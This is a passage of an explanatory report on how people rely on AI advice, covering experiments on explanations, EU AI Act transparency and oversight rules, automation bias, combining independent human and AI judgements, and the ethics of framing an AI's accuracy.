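A fuller explanation does not always make people rely more on an AI's advice. *Humans in XAI* (2024) reports an experiment in which a virtual agent called Floka advised 742 people on choices between lotteries. People relied on its advice more when it gave a selective explanation, with only the main points, than when it gave a complete one. In some comparisons, they relied on it more when it gave no explanation at all. These results suggest that giving reasons does not always make an AI look more competent.

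A short explanation may be easier to understand, or it may give people fewer points to disagree with. The experiment can't easily show whether greater reliance led to better choices, because the best lottery depends partly on how much risk a person likes to take. Even when explanations increased reliance, they did not necessarily make people trust the agent more.

### Comparing people with an ideal user

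How often people follow an AI says little about whether they follow it in the right cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two by comparing real people with an ideal user who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. They consider cases in which the person and the AI disagree, and calculate four scores:

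1. **Baseline:** the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
2. **Ideal score:** the score of someone who knows how likely each of them is to be right, given everything they can see about the case.
3. **Ideal score at the person's own rate:** the score of an ideal user who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but can choose the cases.
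4. **Actual score:** what the real person achieves.

The gap between the second and third scores is the "reliance loss", the amount lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The gap between the third and fourth is the "discrimination loss", the amount lost by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and ideal scores, which is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

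#### An example with 100 apartments

Suppose a letting agent and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 apartments should rent for more than $1,000, so one of them is right each time. Seventy of the apartments are ordinary, and the AI is right on 80% of them. The owners of the other 30 have renovated since the AI's data were collected, and the AI is right on 20% of those. The listings show which apartments are renovated.

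Always following the AI gives 62 right answers (56 + 6), and always following the agent gives 38. An ideal user would follow the AI on the ordinary apartments and the agent on the renovated ones, which gives 80 right answers (56 + 24). The table compares this ideal with what the agent might do in practice.

| | Follows AI on ordinary apartments | Follows AI on renovated apartments | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
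|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 70 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent, no explanation | 45 | 15 | 56 | 6 | 18 |
| Agent, persuasive explanation | 50 | 20 | 56 | 0 | 24 |
| Agent, informative explanation | 55 | 5 | 68 | 6 | 6 |

Without an explanation, the agent follows the AI 60 times. An ideal user limited to following it 60 times would do so only on ordinary apartments and get 74 right answers. The agent therefore loses six right answers by following the AI too rarely and 18 by following it on the wrong apartments. These losses are 33% and 100% of the available gain of 18.

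The persuasive explanation makes the agent follow the AI 70 times, which is the ideal rate, but the agent still gets only 56 answers right. A researcher who measured only how often people follow advice would wrongly conclude that the explanation had worked perfectly. From the informative explanation, the agent might learn that the AI's data are three years old and remember to look for renovations. The agent still follows the AI 60 times but gets 12 more answers right.

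Even the ideal user follows wrong advice on 14 ordinary apartments and rejects correct advice on six renovated ones. The case-by-case definitions count the 14 as over-reliance and the six as under-reliance, although nobody could have avoided these errors with the information available.

#### Why an ideal user needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues (2025) prove that an explanation cannot improve the ideal user's score. A program produces the explanation from the AI's inputs and answer, so someone who has both and uses them perfectly learns nothing new from it. In the example, the ideal user gets 80 answers right with or without an explanation. Explanations can therefore help only because real people overlook or misuse information they already have.

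The proof assumes that the user can see every input used in the explanation. If the AI had the renovation dates but the listing did not show them, an explanation that mentioned them would help even an ideal user.

An explanation that reads "two bedrooms, close to transit" for both ordinary and renovated apartments does not help the agent tell them apart, but it can still make the agent follow the AI more often. At the extreme, the agent would always follow the AI and get 62 answers right instead of 56. An instruction to follow the AI would have the same effect.

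#### What the method shows in real experiments

Guo and colleagues (2025) found a case close to this in data from Gagan Bansal and others, whose participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Even explanations written by human experts made no measurable difference.

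Bansal and others also gave people multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. Explanations did not significantly improve their performance, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues (2024) agree that people followed the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but calculate that merely following it less often would have helped them very little. Nearly all of the gap between their performance and the ideal user's came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

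The main calculation assumes an ideal user who effectively knows whether the person or the AI is right on each question, so the discrimination loss it measures includes some that no one could realistically avoid. Guo and colleagues report that a less demanding version led to the same conclusions.

People can also leave much of an AI's information unused. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* describes a task in which people looked for signs of fake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the usable information. People's decisions contained about 15% without the AI and only about 30% with it, although copying the AI would have kept the full 65%.

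### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain advice in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a chart of feature scores but not necessarily easy to check. The written directions through the mazes were clear, yet people followed wrong advice about as often with them as without them. A language model can also write fluent reasons for a wrong answer, as the chat assistant did in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

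Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026), in *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*, compared three kinds of text written by GPT-5 mini. They had 397 people in the United Kingdom describe an ideal partner for two tasks by dividing 100 points among sociability, attractiveness, trustworthiness and competence. One task involved trusting a partner with money, and the other involved solving puzzles together. After a first attempt, each participant saw one of the following and could then revise their answer:

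- a recommended division of the points
- a recommended division with an explanation
- a "knowledge nudge", which gave information about the traits that matter for the task but did not recommend any numbers

Explanations and nudges made the AI seem more intellectually and socially capable, but did not change how free people felt to make their own decision. People who thought the AI was more intelligent relied on it more. In both tasks, this perceived intelligence helped explain the link between the type of text and reliance. The type of text also affected reliance directly, but only in the puzzle task.

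These results support the idea that explanations work partly by making an AI look competent. Participants rated the AI before they made their final decision, so unlike in Matschak and colleagues' experiment, the ratings could not be a reaction to having followed its advice. However, people who agreed with the advice may have rated the AI as more intelligent because they agreed, and would have followed the advice anyway.

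The comparison between nudges and the other texts is less reliable. For recommendations with numbers, the researchers measured how closely a person's final division of points matched the AI's. The nudges contained no numbers, so the researchers checked whether the person had ranked at least three of the four traits as the nudge implied. Any difference in reliance could come partly from the different scoring rules. The researchers also included no deliberately wrong advice, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any of the texts helped people reject it.

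Haduong and Smith's study did include wrong advice, and its results suggest that explanations from a language model can do more than persuade, at least when mistakes carry no penalty. But Rahman and colleagues showed, using tailored arguments, that a language model can also persuade people to accept a recommendation it was simply told to defend.

### When explanations help

On average, explanations do little to improve decisions. Guo and colleagues (2025) cite a recent meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which about half of the studies provided explanations, and the explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. According to *Humans in XAI*, an earlier meta-analysis, from 2022, found that results varied widely and that explanations did not always lead people to follow advice.

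Explanations can help in some experiments and harm in others even when their average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier experiments that tested explanations of which inputs mattered most to a particular answer. These explanations improved appropriate reliance in two experiments, worsened it in two and had no effect in one.

Explanations have succeeded most clearly in tasks where they expose the AI's mistakes and checking them takes much less work than doing the task alone. A large maze with a highlighted route meets both conditions. Answering a question about a long contract could too, if the AI cites the exact clause it relied on. The reader can check one clause in a minute, and will notice if it doesn't support the answer. The citation would save little effort if the contract were only a page long.

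People also need some knowledge to check the explanation against. In Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment, the type of explanation detectably affected reliance only among people who were already fairly good at the task. But examples made these people somewhat more likely to accept wrong advice, despite their knowledge.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify each answer. Guo and colleagues (2025) disagree, because information about when an AI tends to fail can also help people choose. In the apartment example, a note that the AI is usually wrong about renovated apartments would not let an agent verify any single rent, but an agent who acted on it could reach the ideal score of 80. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, people also did better when they saw the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw highlighted words. But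 the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have done better still by always following it.

Guo and colleagues (2025) recommend checking whether an explanation could help before testing it on users. A hospital, for example, could have doctors diagnose a sample of cases without explanations and see what useful information they miss. If the proposed explanation does not draw attention to that information, there is little reason to expect it to improve decisions. If it does, the hospital could compare it with a meaningless explanation of the same length, using a set of cases that includes some the AI gets wrong. If the real explanation performs no better, it is probably only persuading people.

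## Transparency as a remedy, and the alternatives

Explanations have mixed effects on how well people use AI advice. But better reliance is only one reason to want transparency, and the others would still apply if explanations never improved decisions. Organisations can also improve decisions without explanations, for instance by having a person and an AI judge each case separately and then combining their answers.

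### What transparency is for

Suppose a bank's AI system recommends rejecting a loan because it recorded only half of the applicant's income. Several people might want to know how it reached that recommendation, each for a different purpose.

| Purpose | Who needs the information | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Better reliance | The loan officer | The officer accepts more of the right recommendations and rejects more of the wrong ones |
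| Contesting a decision | The applicant | The applicant finds the mistake and gets the decision corrected |
| Auditing | A regulator or outside auditor | The auditor finds faults that recur across many decisions |
| Accountability | Managers and courts | They can establish who was responsible for a bad decision |

Experiments on reliance put people in the loan officer's position. An officer with fifty files may skim the explanation and approve the AI's rejection. The applicant has only one file to read, knows their own income and badly wants the loan, so an explanation that doesn't help the officer could still be enough for the applicant.

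The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who can't see why a decision went against them can't challenge it, and that companies then escape scrutiny. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry, adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. This is the best argument for a right to an explanation, and it doesn't depend on how explanations affect reliance.

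An auditor can compare thousands of decisions to check whether the system rejects people from one district far more often than people with the same income elsewhere. A single explanation that mentions the applicant's postcode may look harmless even when this pattern exists.

If a fluent explanation can persuade a user to accept wrong advice, as the reliance experiments suggest, it might also persuade an applicant not to contest a wrong rejection. The explanation therefore has to contain something the applicant can check. Someone who earns €2,800 a month will learn little from "insufficient income", but will immediately see the mistake in "monthly income of €1,400".

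### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Most of the Act's duties on transparency and oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. A tool that recommends rents or clearance prices probably falls outside this category.

Three provisions matter most here, and the European Commission publishes the current text of each:

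- *Article 13* requires providers to give deployers instructions that state how accurate the system is, what might make it less accurate and what risks it poses. Deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- *Article 14* requires providers to design systems that people can oversee. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.
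- *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The law firm Steptoe notes in *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* that this right doesn't extend to safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the water supply.

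Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. The EU's stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
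| Telling people when they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The EU did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to the *Article 86* page at artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the right it grants may have little practical force yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, that exemption covers Article 86 too.

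The literacy duty applies, but the EU has softened it. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, organisations no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI. They only have to support staff in learning about it.

People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 prohibits organisations from making significant decisions about people by purely automated means, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may add little in practice because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right.

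How far people rely on an AI can determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered lenders who used an automated score but made the final decision themselves. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that a decision can count as automated if it is decisively based on the score, even if a person could have decided otherwise. A loan officer who nearly always follows the score may therefore not count as making the decision under the GDPR.

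The weak results for explanations cast doubt on only part of Article 13. Most of what it requires is information about the system's track record, including its accuracy, known weaknesses and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. It requires information that helps explain the output only "where applicable". Experiments support disclosing track records more than they support giving explanations. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, for example, people who learned the AI's accuracy largely stopped judging it by how often it agreed with them.

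However, the instructions go to the organisation and may not reach the person making the decision. A hospital may receive a written warning that a system often misses one type of tumour, while its radiologists see only a score on a screen. Article 13 will improve reliance more if the hospital shows that warning next to the score in the cases where it is relevant.

### Warning people about automation bias

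Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that making overseers aware of automation bias is enough. The bias has many causes, including tiredness, workload, training, screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The Act explicitly makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness, but the provider controls only the system's design and instructions. If a bank uses the system to assess loans, the bank decides how many files a loan officer handles in a day. An officer with three minutes per file may not have time to check an applicant's income, even if they know about automation bias.

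In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people rejected more bad advice when they had more time, without needing a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the responsibility, because another article of the Act requires them to give overseers the necessary training and support.

A warning could also make people too suspicious. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, although people can also err by rejecting good advice. A provider that wants to appear compliant might encourage overseers to doubt the system more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting mistakes would harm the deployer and the people whose cases the overseers got wrong.

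The duty will also be hard to enforce. One bad decision can't prove automation bias, since the overseer might have made the same mistake alone. A court would also need to know what the right decision was, and people sometimes disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider treats it as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, so it fails the provider's test. But the overseer might reasonably consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't rely on a fixed percentage. It's therefore unclear whether accepting the system's selection would be over-reliance.

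These are legal arguments, not experimental results, and they leave open whether a well-designed warning might help. They show that a provider could technically comply with Article 14 by including a paragraph in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to the current state of research on how people use AI, so providers would have to keep up with what works.

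### Information and labels in a cheating game

Even information that people read and understand may not change what they do. Engelmann and colleagues tested this with a game in which people could cheat by delegating a task to an algorithm. Some participants were told which of their inputs would lead to which behaviour by the algorithm. Independently of this, some saw neutral labels such as "maximize profit", while others saw morally charged ones such as "maximize cheating".

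Participants engaged with the information and understood it, but it did not reduce cheating. The charged labels reduced cheating substantially. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people who might misuse AI need to face the moral side of what they are doing, not just learn how the system works.

This experiment measured honesty rather than reliance. Participants gave instructions to an algorithm and didn't have to judge whether its advice was right. More information unsurprisingly made no difference, because someone who cheats knowingly doesn't lack information, but a loan officer who accepts a wrong recommendation may well lack the information needed to recognize the mistake.

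The labels may also have worked partly because the researchers would see what people chose. Selecting "maximize cheating" means admitting to cheating, which is more embarrassing than selecting "maximize profit". Staff who use an algorithm without anyone watching might respond less strongly to the labels.

### Giving up accuracy for transparency

The systems that are easiest to understand are sometimes less accurate than more complex ones, so an organisation may have to choose between transparency and accuracy. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose a system on behalf of an organisation for use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. The options were a fully transparent system with 75% accuracy, a partly transparent one with 85% and an opaque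 one with 95%.

On average, people's choices fell almost exactly midway between accuracy and explanation. They leaned more towards accuracy in medicine, where the odds of preferring a more accurate system were 1.7 to 1.9 times those in the other three fields. Perhaps they thought a wrong diagnosis would do more harm, or that they wouldn't understand a medical explanation anyway.

The researchers also described the same performance as either an accuracy rate or an error rate. They expected the error wording to lead more people to choose the most accurate system, but the wording had no significant effect. The odds of preferring the most accurate system were 0.81 times as high with the accuracy wording as with the error wording (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.14), so a modest effect remains possible.

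The wording did change what people thought of the system they had chosen. Those who read about accuracy rates rated its competence 0.17 points higher and their trust in it 0.18 points higher on five-point scales. Here again, trust and behaviour did not change together, although the behaviour was choosing a system, not following its advice.

People who choose the transparent system to improve decisions may be asking a lot of its users. In 100 cases, the 75% system makes 25 mistakes and the 95% system makes five. To match the results of simply following the opaque system, users of the transparent one would have to correct 20 of its 25 mistakes without adding any of their own. In most of the experiments on explanations, people fell far short of this. Choosing the transparent system makes more sense for a bank that has to justify its rejections to applicants, because the bank may be unable to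 do so with the opaque system, however accurate that system is.

### Combining independent judgements

If people find it hard to tell good advice from bad, one solution is not to ask them to. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, for decisions with two possible answers:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
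2. The AI judges the same case.
3. If they agree, their answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice either, breaks the tie.

The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the second person only has to work on the disputed cases. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, then:

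accuracy of the tree = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with them, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. If people are 70% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate, the tree is right about 83% of the time, which is better than either alone.

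Berger and colleagues applied the tree to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate was about 4.5 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3).

The advantage came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed, about a third of the total. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, people who received advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers sided against the AI only 47% of the time. The table applies these averages to 1,000 cases, of which about 340 would be disputed.

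| How to settle the 340 disputed cases | Right when the AI is right (210 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (130 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person decides after seeing the advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| Always follow the AI | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| Always follow the first person | 0 | 130 | 130 |

On average, the tree does no better than following the AI. Its advantage over full automation is that a person has approved every decision, which may be necessary for legal or ethical reasons. The results also vary by task. In some tasks, people with advice already did better than the AI alone and the tree did better still, while in others the tree only narrowed the gap to the AI.

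The tree is also a poor safeguard against an AI that is often wrong. It was about 10 percentage points more accurate than people given the AI's advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those figures held elsewhere, the tree would be more accurate overall as long as the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. In these data, the AI was right 77% of the time.

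#### Comparison with explained advice

Four of the data sets also included people who received explanations, in 16 conditions. The tree was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and less accurate in three. For expert dermatologists, adding explanations to plain advice did not improve accuracy, while the tree raised it by 3 points.

This comparison is slightly biased toward the tree. In three of the 16 conditions, people saw highlighted words or similar examples but not the AI's answer, so they were not really receiving explained advice. Even if the tree won all three, it still won eight of the other 13.

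The tree's three losses all came from Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time. Because the tiebreaker was practically guessing, the formula puts the tree's accuracy at only about 70%, even with an AI that is 87% accurate.

Berger and colleagues also separated people's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general willingness to take advice. They measured the first as:

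discrimination = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

Here, z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong scores 0, and someone who follows 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice scores about 2. On average, people followed 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a score of 0.43. Explanations had no consistent effect on discrimination or on willingness to take advice. A warning about automation bias would hardly help these people either, since they already rejected about two-thirds of the right advice that contradicted them.

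#### What the tree costs

The second person had to judge between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the task. At the average of about a third, the organisation would pay for roughly seven extra judgements for each additional correct decision. That may be worthwhile for cancer diagnoses but not for hotel reviews.

The results depended heavily on who broke the ties. When the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third of participants, the least accurate people did 17 points better than they did with AI advice. When the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third, everyone did slightly worse than with advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the first judgement and senior doctors settle only the disputes.

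Berger and colleagues tested the tree by combining answers that people had already given on their own, not by running it with live participants. In practice, a tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed, and the first person might take less care knowing that someone else would handle the difficult cases. The tree also uses more human labour than the single advised person they compared it with. A fairer test would let the advised person consult a colleague too.

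When the estimate is a number, such as a rent, the person and the AI will rarely agree exactly, so the organisation would have to average their estimates instead. Equal weights can be a bad choice. In Greiner and colleagues' Airbnb task, the best combination gave the AI far more weight than the person. The organisation should therefore set the weights using past cases where it knows the right answer.

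EU law already uses a version of this idea. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The two people check the match independently of each other but not of the AI, because both know whom it has identified. To get the full benefit, at least one of them would have to compare the images without knowing the AI's answer.

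### Requiring a first answer

A cheaper option, which doesn't require a second person, is to make people record their own answer before they see the AI's. They then can't anchor on the AI's answer. But the evidence suggests that this protects people from wrong advice mainly by making them resist all advice. The veterinary radiologists who diagnosed first hardly ever changed their diagnosis after seeing the AI's advice.

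Whether resistance to advice helps depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree. In Berger and colleagues' data, people followed right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. At those rates, always following the AI would lead to better decisions if the AI were right in more than about 55% of disagreements, and it was right in about 62%. Having people answer first is therefore most useful when they are about as good as the AI, and least useful when the AI is much better.

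Berger and colleagues cite early evidence that relying on AI can harm learning, but that it may help when people first try to solve the problem themselves. A hospital that wants its trainees to be able to diagnose without the AI in ten years might accept some lost accuracy now by having them try each case before they see the AI's advice.

A manager can also use recorded first answers to check whether a loan officer who nearly always agrees with the AI reaches the same conclusions alone. The records could also matter legally. Laux and Ruschemeier say it is almost impossible for outsiders to prove that a person really made a decision, and a timestamped log of first answers would be useful evidence.

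People who are short of time may type anything to get to the advice, which would make the log worthless. An organisation could reduce this problem by requiring a first answer in only a random tenth of cases. That would be enough to monitor reliance over time and would take less of people's time, but it would not protect them from anchoring in the other cases.

### Testing in both directions and under both frames

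An organisation can also test how its staff or customers respond to different kinds of advice before choosing a design. The test should include advice in both directions, because an explanation can raise reliance in only one direction, as counterfactual explanations did in the Basel experiment.

The wording of an AI's accuracy, which is framing in the strict sense, can also affect how much people rely on it. Hunsicker and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Kim and Song in which people accepted more of an AI's answers when they read that it was 80% accurate than when they read that it had a 20% error rate. They accepted even more when they read nothing about its accuracy. Another experiment, from 2019, found a similar difference between "correct in 8 out of 10 cases" and "incorrect in 2 out of 10 cases".

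For a rent-setting tool, a test could work as follows:

1. Choose apartments whose owners have since found tenants, so that there is good evidence of what each one was worth.
2. Include equal numbers of recommendations to raise and to lower the rent. In each direction, make some recommendations right and some wrong, in the same proportions and by similar amounts.
3. Have people give a first estimate, then show them the recommendation with one of the two descriptions, chosen at random.
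4. Compare how often people follow right and wrong advice, separately for each direction and each description.

The last step matters because the description that persuades more people may lead to worse decisions. As an invented example, suppose people disagree with an AI about 100 apartments, and the AI is right about 60 of them.

| Description of the AI | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Total times followed | Right decisions |
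|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right 80 times in 100" | 70% | 50% | 62 | 62 |
| "Wrong 20 times in 100" | 60% | 25% | 46 | 66 |

A company would pick the first description to get people to use its tool as much as possible, and the second to get good decisions.

If people make the same decisions under both descriptions, the company can ethically use either. If their decisions differ, the wording is affecting them even though the evidence is the same. The test needs cases with known answers because a difference alone doesn't show which wording is better.

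Such tests are expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could become the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers to be unenthusiastic about requiring it for every high-risk system. A large letting website could run the test in a week, but a small clinic would struggle to find enough participants. The provider could do the basic testing for all its customers, though it can't reproduce each clinic's workload. If a test shows that people follow one kind of recommendation too readily, the designer can withhold that recommendation in borderline cases, as McLaughlin and Spiess propose. The designer can also change what the screen emphasises, as Zara did when it added last year's result.

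### Is choosing a frame manipulation?

If the company in the example chose the wording "right 80 times in 100" because it gets more people to accept its recommendations, it would be influencing them in a way that gives them no reason to accept the advice, probably without their noticing. The same technique would work just as well for a bad system. An explanation at least gives people reasons they can examine and reject.

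The usual reply is that no presentation is neutral. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised this argument in their 2008 book *Nudge*. The company has to describe its system somehow, and any description will affect some people. If the company refuses to think about these effects, they will still occur, but it won't know what they are.

That reply shows that using a frame isn't wrong in itself, but it doesn't justify every reason for choosing one. A surgeon has to describe the risks of an operation in some way, but it would be wrong to quote survival rates instead of death rates in order to fill the hospital's operating theatre. A more balanced frame is often available, too. The company could write that its system is right 80 times in 100 and wrong 20 times. The order might still influence readers, but they would see both figures.

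It therefore matters whose goals the frame serves. In Bizer and colleagues' experiment, describing the decision as a chance to gain money led more students to choose the algorithm, which gave them better odds of the same prize. Students probably had no reason to object, since presumably they all preferred €5 to €2. Rahman and colleagues' stock rankings are different because any order was defensible. A designer can't justify steering people by saying they got a better answer when no answer is better by their own standards.

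Companies also have their own interests. A letting website that earns a fee for each new tenancy benefits when owners ask for low rents, because cheap apartments rent quickly. The company may sincerely believe that owners are too reluctant to lower their prices, but it isn't the right judge of that. It can check its wording by asking whether it would be willing to tell owners what it chose and why. If the wording would stop working once owners knew the reason, or if they would be angry to learn it, the company probably shouldn't use it.

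Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. Choosing between showing an accuracy rate and an error rate would rarely fall under this ban, so designers still make most decisions about framing.

Combining independent judgements avoids much of the problem, because nobody has to be persuaded to follow the AI. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each judgement, but can do so openly and check the choice against results.
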